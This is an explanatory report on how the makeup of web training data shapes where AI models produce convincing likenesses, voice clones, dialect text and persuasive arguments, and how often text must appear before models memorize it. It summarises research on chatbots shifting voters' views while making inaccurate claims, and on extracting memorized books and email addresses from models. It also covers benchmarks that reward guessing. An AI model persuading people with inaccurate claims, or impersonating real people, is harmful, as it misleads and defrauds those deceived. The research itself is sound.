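# How the makeup of web training data shapes where AI models are most persuasive

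## What web training data contains and what it means for a model to be convincing

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images and speech from very large collections of examples, most of which companies and research groups copy from the public web. The web covers the world unevenly. A head of state appears in millions of documents, while a village pharmacist appears in two or three. A single crawl contains hundreds of millions of pages in English but roughly two thousand in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

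It is natural to guess from this that models are most convincing where coverage is highest. "Coverage" here means the amount of usable material in the training data about a person, topic, language or way of speaking. If the guess is right, a faked message from a film star in standard American English would fool more people than one from a neighbour in a regional dialect. Testing this requires counting what the data contains and defining "convincing" as something an experiment can measure, because people use the word for at least four different outcomes.

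### From web pages to a training collection

Many collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software visits web pages and saves copies. It publishes a new release about once a month. Common Crawl reported that its November 2026 release contained 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

Nobody trains on that raw material. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, lists six steps between the sources and the model. The builders filter by language, then by quality, then by content. They then remove duplicates, mix in other sources such as academic papers and code, and split the text into tokens, the words and word pieces a model processes. For a later model in the series, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common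 Crawl releases and kept 9.7 billion, about one in 26.

The quality filter builds somebody's idea of good writing into the data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out whether a model's training data included a given text, the web portion of the OLMo 2 data is the top 10 percent of an already cleaned crawl. A classifier, a small program that scores each page, did the ranking. (Filters of this kind can also throw out text in dialect.)

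Removing duplicates also changes the counts. The usual tool, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, applies many scrambling functions to them, and keeps the smallest value from each function. Two documents that share 80 percent of their word runs will agree on about 80 of every 100 values, so the program can spot near-copies without comparing full texts. It then groups the matches and keeps one document from each group. If 5,000 sites copied a speech word for word, the program keeps only one copy, but 5,000 differently worded articles about the speaker all stay, so famous people remain well covered.

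Some builders restore part of the repetition that deduplication removes. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, gives each remaining document a weight that grows with the size of its cluster of duplicates, but caps the weight for very large clusters because those tend to be spam or boilerplate. How often a text appears on the web therefore differs from how often it appears in training, and relating the two is possible only with the builders' records.

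Image collections are built from the same crawls. A page's code often includes a short description of a picture, called alt text, which screen readers read aloud to blind users. Builders save the picture's address with this text, use a model to score how well the two match, and drop the poor matches. LAION-5B, an open collection from 2022, was built this way. For coverage of individual people, the caption matters as much as the picture. A model can learn about faces and beaches from a thousand holiday photos captioned "us at the beach", but it has no way to connect any of those faces with a name.

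Earlier models also wrote or edited a growing part of the crawl. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million crawled pages and corrected for errors in their detection tools. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5 percent among the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6 percent among the most connected. One would look to those small sites for material on obscure people and places, so new pages there may add less first-hand information than they appear to.

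### Languages, countries and names

Language is the easiest kind of coverage to measure, because Common Crawl runs a language detector over every release. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English made up 40.58 percent of pages in the July 2026 release, Turkish 1.35 percent, Persian 0.70 percent and Arabic 0.65 percent. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of the March 2026 release beside its number of speakers. Combined with that release's total of 1.97 billion pages, these figures give a rough count of pages per thousand speakers.

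| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | about 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | about 870 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | about 90 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | about 2,300 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | about 35 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | about 2,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | about 2.5 |
| Dzongkha | 0.17 | 0.0001 | about 12 |

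The last column does not track the number of speakers. Icelandic has about 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog, largely because people in the Philippines do so much of their online writing in English. The detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. All these shares are also based on pages, which vary in length, whereas a model's training data is measured in tokens.

English's apparent share of the web also depends on which sites or pages are counted. The survey company W3Techs, which Mortazavi and colleagues cite, found English on 49.6 percent of websites whose language it could identify. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for only about 20 percent of all web pages in 2026. If that is roughly right, English makes up a much larger share of Common Crawl than of the web. Common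 Crawl has acknowledged that it overrepresents English, and since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. Later stages of preparing training data may widen the gap. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found that English made up 42 percent of Common Crawl pages but 57 percent of the data volume on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets. By comparison, about 18 percent of the world's people speak English.

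Page share is a crude measure, but it predicts how well models translate a language. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, and found that quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's page share (0.86). The same models did poorly at spotting hard grammatical errors, even in languages they translated competently, so a model can produce fluent text in a language it has a shaky command of. When a language has few pages, a single kind of source can also make up more of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces as many as 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur to state media, compared with half a percent or less in English releases from 2013 to 2020.

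The frequency of names within a single language is just as uneven. Chan, Huang and colleagues counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the OLMo 2 data for *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million, though Brazil has about fifteen times the area and three times the population of France.

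Mentions of people are harder to count than mentions of countries. A text search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, misses every sentence that calls them "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. To address this, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels each mention in English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing it refers to. More than 97 percent of the passages retrieved with these labels were about the right subject, compared with as few as 27 percent for plain text search. Most published counts of how often a person appears come from text search, so they may be unreliable for people with common names.

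### The long tail

The pattern in these counts is called a Zipf distribution. An item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so if the most-mentioned item appears *C* times, the item at rank *r* appears about *C*/*r* times.

Suppose a collection mentions 1,000 people, and the number of times it mentions each person is inversely proportional to their rank. If the most famous person has 10,000 mentions, the tenth has 1,000, the hundredth has 100 and the last has 10. The total is about 74,900 mentions. The top ten people account for 39 percent of them. The 900 people ranked below 100, known as the long tail, share 31 percent, an average of about 25 mentions each.

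Suppose a model needs 100 mentions of a person before it can say anything reliable about them. Only the first 100 people qualify. A collection ten times the size, with the same proportions, would have enough mentions of all 1,000. More data therefore does help the model cover less-mentioned people, but each further extension requires multiplying the size of the whole collection, and most private individuals have no pages for a larger crawl to find.

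### Pretraining, post-training and material supplied at the moment of use

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in text from the whole collection. For Olmo 3, this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, using much smaller, selected datasets. Developers show the model examples of good answers, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reward it for outputs that pass some test. A developer who wanted a more persuasive model could reward persuasion at this stage. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is no longer sharp, since Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage between them.

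The third source of material is the user, who can paste a person's emails into the prompt, attach a photograph, or give a speech model a recording of the person's voice. This requires no training, so a model can imitate even someone who doesn't appear in its training data. Counting how often people appear in pretraining data is therefore not enough to determine who is at risk.

Information in a prompt does not always override what a model learned in training. Gottesman and colleagues put altered facts in their models' prompts and found that these had less influence when the two names in the fact had often appeared together in the training data. Their largest model had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence that this resistance exists than of how strong it is in a commercial system.

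### Four meanings of "convincing"

A *recognizable likeness* is an output in which people can tell who or what the model is imitating. Researchers measure it by asking viewers to name the person, or by running face-recognition or speaker-recognition software that scores how closely the output matches genuine samples. An output can be a recognizable likeness even if it is obviously a cartoon.

*Passing as real or human* means that people take a model's output for a genuine photograph, recording or human-written text. The usual measure is detection accuracy, the share of items that people label correctly. Suppose listeners hear 100 real clips and 100 AI-made ones, and label 80 of the real clips "real" and 45 of the AI clips "AI". Their accuracy is (80 + 45) / 200, or 62.5 percent, somewhat better than the 50 percent they would get by guessing, even though 55 of the 100 AI clips passed as real.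 Accuracy also depends on the mix: if only one clip in a hundred were fake, a listener who called every clip real would score 99 percent without detecting any fakes. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the proportion of fakes and the rate at which they passed as real.

Measuring whether a model *changes a belief* requires a control group. Suppose 2,000 people will rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Before rating it, a random half read a message from a model and the rest read something unrelated. The first half average 49 and the control group 43, so the persuasion effect is 6 points. If both groups had started at 40, comparing the first group's ratings before and after the message would have given an effect of 9 points, which includes the 3-point rise that also occurred in the control group. Using an unrelated text as the control tests whether the model persuades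 at all. To test whether it persuades better than a person, researchers can have the control group read a human-written argument instead.

Testing the guess about coverage means comparing languages, and a study large enough to show that a model persuades may be much too small to show that it persuades better in one language than in another. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the 95 percent margin of error on the 6-point effect is about 2.2 points either way. If a second experiment of the same size, in Tagalog, found an effect of 4 points, the gap between the languages would be 2 points with a margin of about 3.1, and the researchers could not tell it from zero.

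*Causing an action* means getting people to donate, click, vote or send money. Researchers again compare random groups, but count what people do. If 12 percent of the message group and 9 percent of the control group donate, the effect is 3 percentage points. Many studies ask only what people intend to do, which is weaker evidence.

These outcomes often occur separately. A chatbot can change the mind of a reader who knows it is a machine. An employee can wire money after a call in a cloned version of the boss's voice without changing any opinion about the world. Good coverage in the training data might help a model produce a convincing likeness without helping it change minds or prompt action.

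### Whose training data outsiders can read

Developers often describe a model as open when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced. Researchers can use the weights to run and probe the model, but the weights don't show what data it was trained on. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists more than twenty model families with downloadable weights, but only a handful of developers also publish the training data.

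| What outsiders can inspect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Olmo, Marin, Apertus, LLM360's K2-V2 |
| Weights only | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek |
| Neither | Claude, and the main commercial GPT and Gemini models |

The most capable commercial models are in the bottom row. Nobody outside the companies that make them can count how often a person or dialect appeared in their training data, so researchers use stand-ins such as Common Crawl shares or counts from an open collection. Burkert and colleagues used one for their 0.86 correlation. Such stand-ins are reasonable for pretraining, since most developers draw on similar crawls, but they leave out licensed data and post-training. Burkert and colleagues encountered this limitation when they sorted their languages into tiers. Korean and Arabic both have a smaller page share than Czech or Indonesian, but the researchers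 placed them in the top tier because the leading laboratories put dedicated effort into Korean and Arabic.

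## Three views on whether models convince most where their data is thickest

Burkert and colleagues assumed that a laboratory's later work can make up for thinner pretraining data when they placed Korean and Arabic in the top tier. Researchers who try to explain where models are most persuasive disagree about this, among other things, and their arguments fall roughly into three views. The coverage view is that a model best reproduces what appeared most often in its pretraining data. The adaptation view is that what people add afterwards matters more, whether through post-training, prompts, search results or a short sample of the target. The audience view is that success depends mainly on what the audience already knows and can check. Some of the researchers below give reasons for more than one view.

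### The coverage view

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly for each example, so a face that appears thousands of times shapes the weights far more than one that appears twice. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) argue that ChatGPT's ability to draw someone probably depends on how many similar faces were in its training data, and a celebrity's own photos are the closest match. They therefore suggest, as an idea for future work, that a celebrity's online prevalence may predict how realistic the generated images are. They had no access to the training data, and their support for the idea is anecdotal, from early trials with the tool.

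Two earlier studies could count training examples. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared generated pictures of celebrities and politicians with training pictures of the same people. Likeness scores were close to zero for people with few training images and rose with the number of images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in image recognition, where each equal gain in accuracy required exponentially more examples of the thing pictured.

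Suppose accuracy rises by 8 points with every tenfold increase in examples. For someone with 10 pictures, 90 more would add 8 points, but someone with 100,000 would need 900,000 more for the same gain. Accuracy should then be about the same for two film stars with very different numbers of photographs, and the large differences should be between famous people and the many people with few photographs. The correlation Burkert and colleagues found was also between translation quality and the logarithm of page share.

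*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses experiments in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for election candidates. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, and chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai infer that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, a model should argue best on subjects where it has plenty of facts to draw on. But a difference in accuracy doesn't show a difference in coverage, because a subject can be covered by many pages that are wrong.

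### The adaptation view

The best case for adaptation in writing style comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three commercial models from 2024 to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which.

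When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, readers with the same creative writing training strongly preferred the human imitations. The odds ratio for stylistic fidelity was 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by continuing its training on that author's complete works. The same readers now favoured the AI passage, choosing it about 74 percent of the time, with an odds ratio of 8.16. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

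How much an author had written made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the result. This seems to count against the coverage view, although even a young novelist's complete works are a lot of text, and the curve described above is flat for amounts that large. A bigger problem is that all 50 authors were acclaimed. Their books, or at least many pages about them, were probably in the pretraining data, so the experiment can't be used to determine whether fine-tuning taught the model a new style or brought out one it had already learned.

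Voice cloning looks like a cleaner case, because the speakers are not famous. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones made from about four minutes of speech per person can sound as real as human voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners who heard a real speaker and that speaker's clone judged them to be the same person in a median of 83 percent of trials, against 11 percent for two different but similar speakers. Pretraining may still have helped, because Lavan and colleagues used only accents that the cloning company's voice design tool already offered, and took their speakers from an existing speech database that the company could also have used.

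A model can make up for an event missing from its training data by searching for it. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues), one referee credited the study's combination of several AI systems with keeping the chatbots' answers up to date. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that post-training raised persuasive effects by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. They expect such methods to matter more than larger models. But they did not compare topics with more and less coverage in the training data, and a larger model trained on the same web data would have the same gaps.

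Pretraining also limits what some kinds of adaptation can achieve. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N, a method in which a model produces *N* answers and a scoring program keeps the best. In the paper, "coverage" means how much probability a pretrained model gives to good answers, not the amount of training material. The paper proves that best-of-N succeeds if and only if good answers already have enough probability.

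If each answer is good with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 12 candidates, that chance is 72 percent when *p* is one in ten, 11 percent when it is one in a hundred, and about 0.1 percent when it is one in ten thousand. Chen and colleagues think a pretrained model is unlikely to reach a useful *p* unless its training data contains good answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own better outputs, probably has a similar limit, though they describe the theory there as less well understood. Search results, voice samples and fine-tuning on new text are different because they add outside information. The adaptation view is therefore much stronger for a voice clone than for a model that picks the best of its own attempts at a dialect that is rare in its training data.

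### The audience view

A picture of an invented person only has to look like a photograph. Models have more images of famous people to learn from, but as Kramer and colleagues point out, a picture of a known person must also fit what viewers remember of that face.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model produces a technically clean fake of a film star in 90 percent of attempts, and viewers who know the face reject 40 percent of the clean ones. Then 54 percent of attempts succeed. For a private person, the model produces a clean fake in only 60 percent of attempts, but strangers reject just 5 percent of those, so 57 percent succeed. Thin coverage in the training data can therefore make deception slightly easier even though it makes the fakes worse.

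The argument extends to opinions. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in the study by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost four points on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by just over two. The shift was roughly 10 to 14 points on legalizing psychedelics, about which most people have presumably heard fewer arguments. Another of the study's referees observed that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that people often assume opinions of Trump are hard to change. Yet the chatbots moved voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland, where people presumably knew their own candidates too. Entrenched loyalties may explain the small effects in the American presidential race better than voters' knowledge does.

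*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on knowledge. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, a real but modest difference. Participants were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If this is typical, a model doesn't need good material on a subject to argue about it, provided it can produce plausible claims and the audience doesn't check them.

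Persuasion also depends on what people believe about the model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party reduced the corrective effect by 28 percent, leaving most of it intact.

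### What each view predicts

| Case | Coverage view | Adaptation view | Audience view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film star's face | Very convincing, because the data holds many captioned photographs | Convincing, but hardly more so than any face for which the user has a good photograph | Harder to pass off, because viewers know the face and can find genuine pictures |
| A private person with one recording online | Poor, because pretraining offers almost nothing that links the name to a voice | Convincing once someone gives the recording to a cloning tool | Fools strangers, but family and friends less often |
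| A short post in a regional dialect | Mostly standard language with a few stock dialect words | Convincing after some genuine posts in the prompt or in fine-tuning | Fools outsiders; speakers of the dialect notice slips, though a short post has room for few |
| An argument about an event after training ended | Vague or out of date | As strong as any other argument once a search tool supplies reports | Strongest early on, while readers know little and have nothing to check it against |

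The private person is the most useful case for separating coverage from adaptation, because coverage predicts failure and adaptation predicts success from the same recording. The film star is a poor test because both predict a good likeness. Developers' rules further complicate the film star case. ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities when Kramer and colleagues named them, so a product may not make everything its underlying model can.

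### Where the views part

One dispute is over whether frequency in the training data predicts ability. It did in the 2024 image studies, but the evidence from newer language models is more mixed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of them, with a gap of only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts. When the researchers asked ordinary questions about the stored facts, the gap often exceeded 25 points. Frequency still predicted performance, but mostly because the models failed to retrieve rare facts they had stored. Even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, where most private people don't have a page.

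The views also differ on whether later material can make up for what pretraining lacked. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not directly produce. Reasoning helps only with material the model already has. A fair test of adding new material would give a model equal amounts about targets that pretraining covered well and targets it covered poorly, such as four minutes of speech each in a common and a rare accent, and measure whether the gap closes. Chakrabarty and colleagues varied the amount of added text but not how well pretraining had covered each author.

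Kramer and colleagues suggest that knowing a face well might make viewers sensitive to small errors in a fake, or might make them tolerant of errors because they have seen the person in many lights and at many ages and are used to variation. Their experiments found only modest benefits from familiarity. Studies of celebrities alone can't easily separate the effect of training coverage from the effect of the viewer's familiarity, because famous people are both well covered and widely known. Asking relatives and strangers to judge the same fakes of a private person would vary familiarity while keeping coverage fixed.

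It is also unclear whether realism changes beliefs at all. Participants in the American election study knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their 2026 chatbots write short, slow replies, people rated the chatbots as more human-like but were less persuaded. A faked recording of a candidate admitting to a crime is different because it offers evidence instead of an argument, and listeners who recognize it as fake have little reason to believe the confession.

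## How often something must appear before a language model knows it

The dispute over frequency is easiest to test with text, because researchers can search an open training collection for a passage or a fact, count how often it occurs, and check what the model does with it. Their answers depend on what they count as knowing. A model may be able to continue a passage word for word without being able to answer a question about its contents in other words, or the reverse.

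### Exact copying

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. They gave the models the openings of roughly 500,000 passages from the Pile, the collection GPT-Neo was trained on, and counted a passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly. They drew equal numbers of passages from each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies, because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text.

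The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the training data, and the share they reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original and 65 percent when prompted with 450, so testing with short prompts misses much of what a model has memorized. Some text is so predictable that any model could complete it, so Carlini and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

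These models are now several years old, and even in 2022 the results differed in other model families. Among passages with 100 copies, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters had memorized 53.6 percent. A T5 model of about the same size, which is trained to fill gaps in text, had memorized 3.5 percent. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which change mattered.

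Part of the explanation is probably that the effect of each copy depends on the size of the whole collection. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other text into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. When a password appeared only once, the models memorized it better if the rest of the collection was smaller. They could also forget inserted text that did not reappear later in training.

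Larger models memorize a text after fewer exposures to it. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a book excerpt before it could recite much of it, and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters needed fewer. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data. The smaller model had memorized up to 50 percent less code.

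*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures on private details. It tested whether email addresses could be recovered from models trained on the Pile, which includes the internal mail of the energy company Enron. The tests recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then climbed steeply.

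A language model can occasionally reproduce a passage that appeared only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined text that Comma, an open model, produced without a prompt. In 18 percent of the outputs containing a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens, the opening of the longest such stretch occurred only once in the training data. In 40 percent, it occurred at least 100 times. The 18 percent is a share of these outputs, not the chance that a text with one copy will resurface. Most passages in a deduplicated collection occur once, so even a tiny chance for each will produce some copies.

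The largest models can recite whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 had memorized most of several books, although the amount varied widely between books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025. The web presumably contains many excerpts from both books, and the study tested only fourteen books in total.

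Most text leaves much less of a trace. *Fine PT-PT Web* gave a model trained on its collection the first half of a document and compared the model's continuation with the second half. In over 99 percent of cases, the longest match was six words or fewer. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on how to study training, also cites tests on Pythia, a family of open models. Programs that tried to work out whether a given text had been in the training data did barely better than guessing.

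### From passages to facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that contained both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting copies of a passage is the wrong measure for facts, because a model can answer a question without reciting anything. To find the documents, Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, a program that matches names to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. The method is rough, because in a check of 300 such documents, only 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

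Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. That is about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, the same kind of curve as in the image studies described earlier.

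Human annotators, who could read the relevant article, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether removing relevant documents makes a model worse at answering. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages, and picked 100 questions from each band of document counts. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model could hardly answer those either.

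A person can therefore appear often in the training data while some facts about them appear rarely. When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. A footballer may feature in a million match reports, only two of which name his sister, so a model could answer questions about his goals reliably but fail on questions about his family.

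Even these joint counts don't fully predict which facts a model knows. Gottesman and colleagues followed a small model through training and found that it learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. Among the most frequent facts, the ones it got right had more often appeared in passages that gave both names in full, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president".

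### Forgetting between encounters

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, looked for a reason why rare facts fail to stick. They took partly trained versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, resumed training, and slipped in descriptions of invented things, such as a government of Mars called Zorgon-Calidus. Some descriptions appeared once. Others appeared ten times, either in identical form or in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, here based on a batch of about 2,000 texts.)

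They then tracked the probability the model gave to the correct words. It jumped just after a description appeared and fell again as training continued on other text. If the description appeared again before the gain had vanished, the next gain added to what was left. The probability fell with the logarithm of the number of steps since the description appeared, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

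Suppose a model sees a fact during training and then loses a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in steps. With these invented numbers, it keeps three quarters of the gain after 10 steps, half after 100, a quarter after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000. If the fact recurs every 100 steps, the model always has about half of its latest gain to build on, but if the fact recurs every 20,000 steps, the model starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts.

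Chang and colleagues use the term *learnability threshold* for the longest gap between appearances of a fact at which a model can still learn it. The threshold is a hypothesis that fits their measurements, and they expect it to vary with the type of fact, for example with how many related facts the data contains and whether other documents contradict the fact.

If learning depends on the gap between mentions, a larger collection does not help by itself. In the earlier example of a collection that mentions 1,000 people, a tenfold increase in size gave each person at least 100 mentions. But if the proportions stay the same, so does the average gap, and the model still does not learn about people whose mentions are too far apart. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger collections help because they are more varied, so some rare facts come up more often.

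Developers can still help a model retain a fact through longer gaps between appearances. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the 1-billion one did. When Chang and colleagues cut the training batch to a sixteenth of its size, their estimate of how much text it took to erase a fact shrank by a factor of dozens. Identical copies of a text produced a bigger immediate gain than reworded ones, but the models forgot it faster, so a model will probably retain facts about a person longer from ten differently worded articles than from ten copies of the same press release.

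### Facts that appear exactly once

Forgetting explains failures on facts that were in the training data, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start with facts missing from it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model whose training data never included the date can only guess or decline to answer.

To estimate how often this will happen, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 percent. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in a collection are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear in the collection.

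For a model trained on *N* statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *N*. *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in the data.

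Suppose a collection contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then *s* is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.9, and the formula would not set a minimum error rate above zero.

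The model's errors are about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The 20 million single statements are used only to estimate how common such people are, so the result would hold even if the model remembered every one of them.

The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has one wording, and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the data is noisy, the wording varies or the questions differ. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, and this is the assumption a developer can avoid. Pretraining pushes a model towards matching the frequencies in its data, so if people in the data usually state a birthday when the subject comes up, the model will too. A model that replied "I don't know" to every unfamiliar name would avoid these errors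 but be badly calibrated. The bound therefore holds for base models, which have only been pretrained, but may not hold after post-training.

Post-training often rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

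The argument also covers only the kinds of facts that often appear just once in the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Santosh Vempala point out that the titles of published articles tend to recur across many documents, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent them.

### Fame and frequency

Because few developers publish their training data, researchers often use a public database to estimate how rare a subject is. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on a large set of people, places and things. It compared how often each appeared in Dolma, the 11-terabyte collection used to train the OLMo models, with how often it appeared in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the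 two counts was 0.29, so one accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other.

Both counts are imperfect measures. A little-known village can have a long Wikidata entry because a volunteer imported official statistics, and the Dolma counts come from text search, which has trouble with common names. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page are a closer measure of fame, but Gottesman and colleagues found that they also predicted a model's accuracy less well than the number of training passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

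The number of documents about a person in an open crawl is a much better guide to how well a closed model covers them than how famous they are. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five training collections, and the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97.

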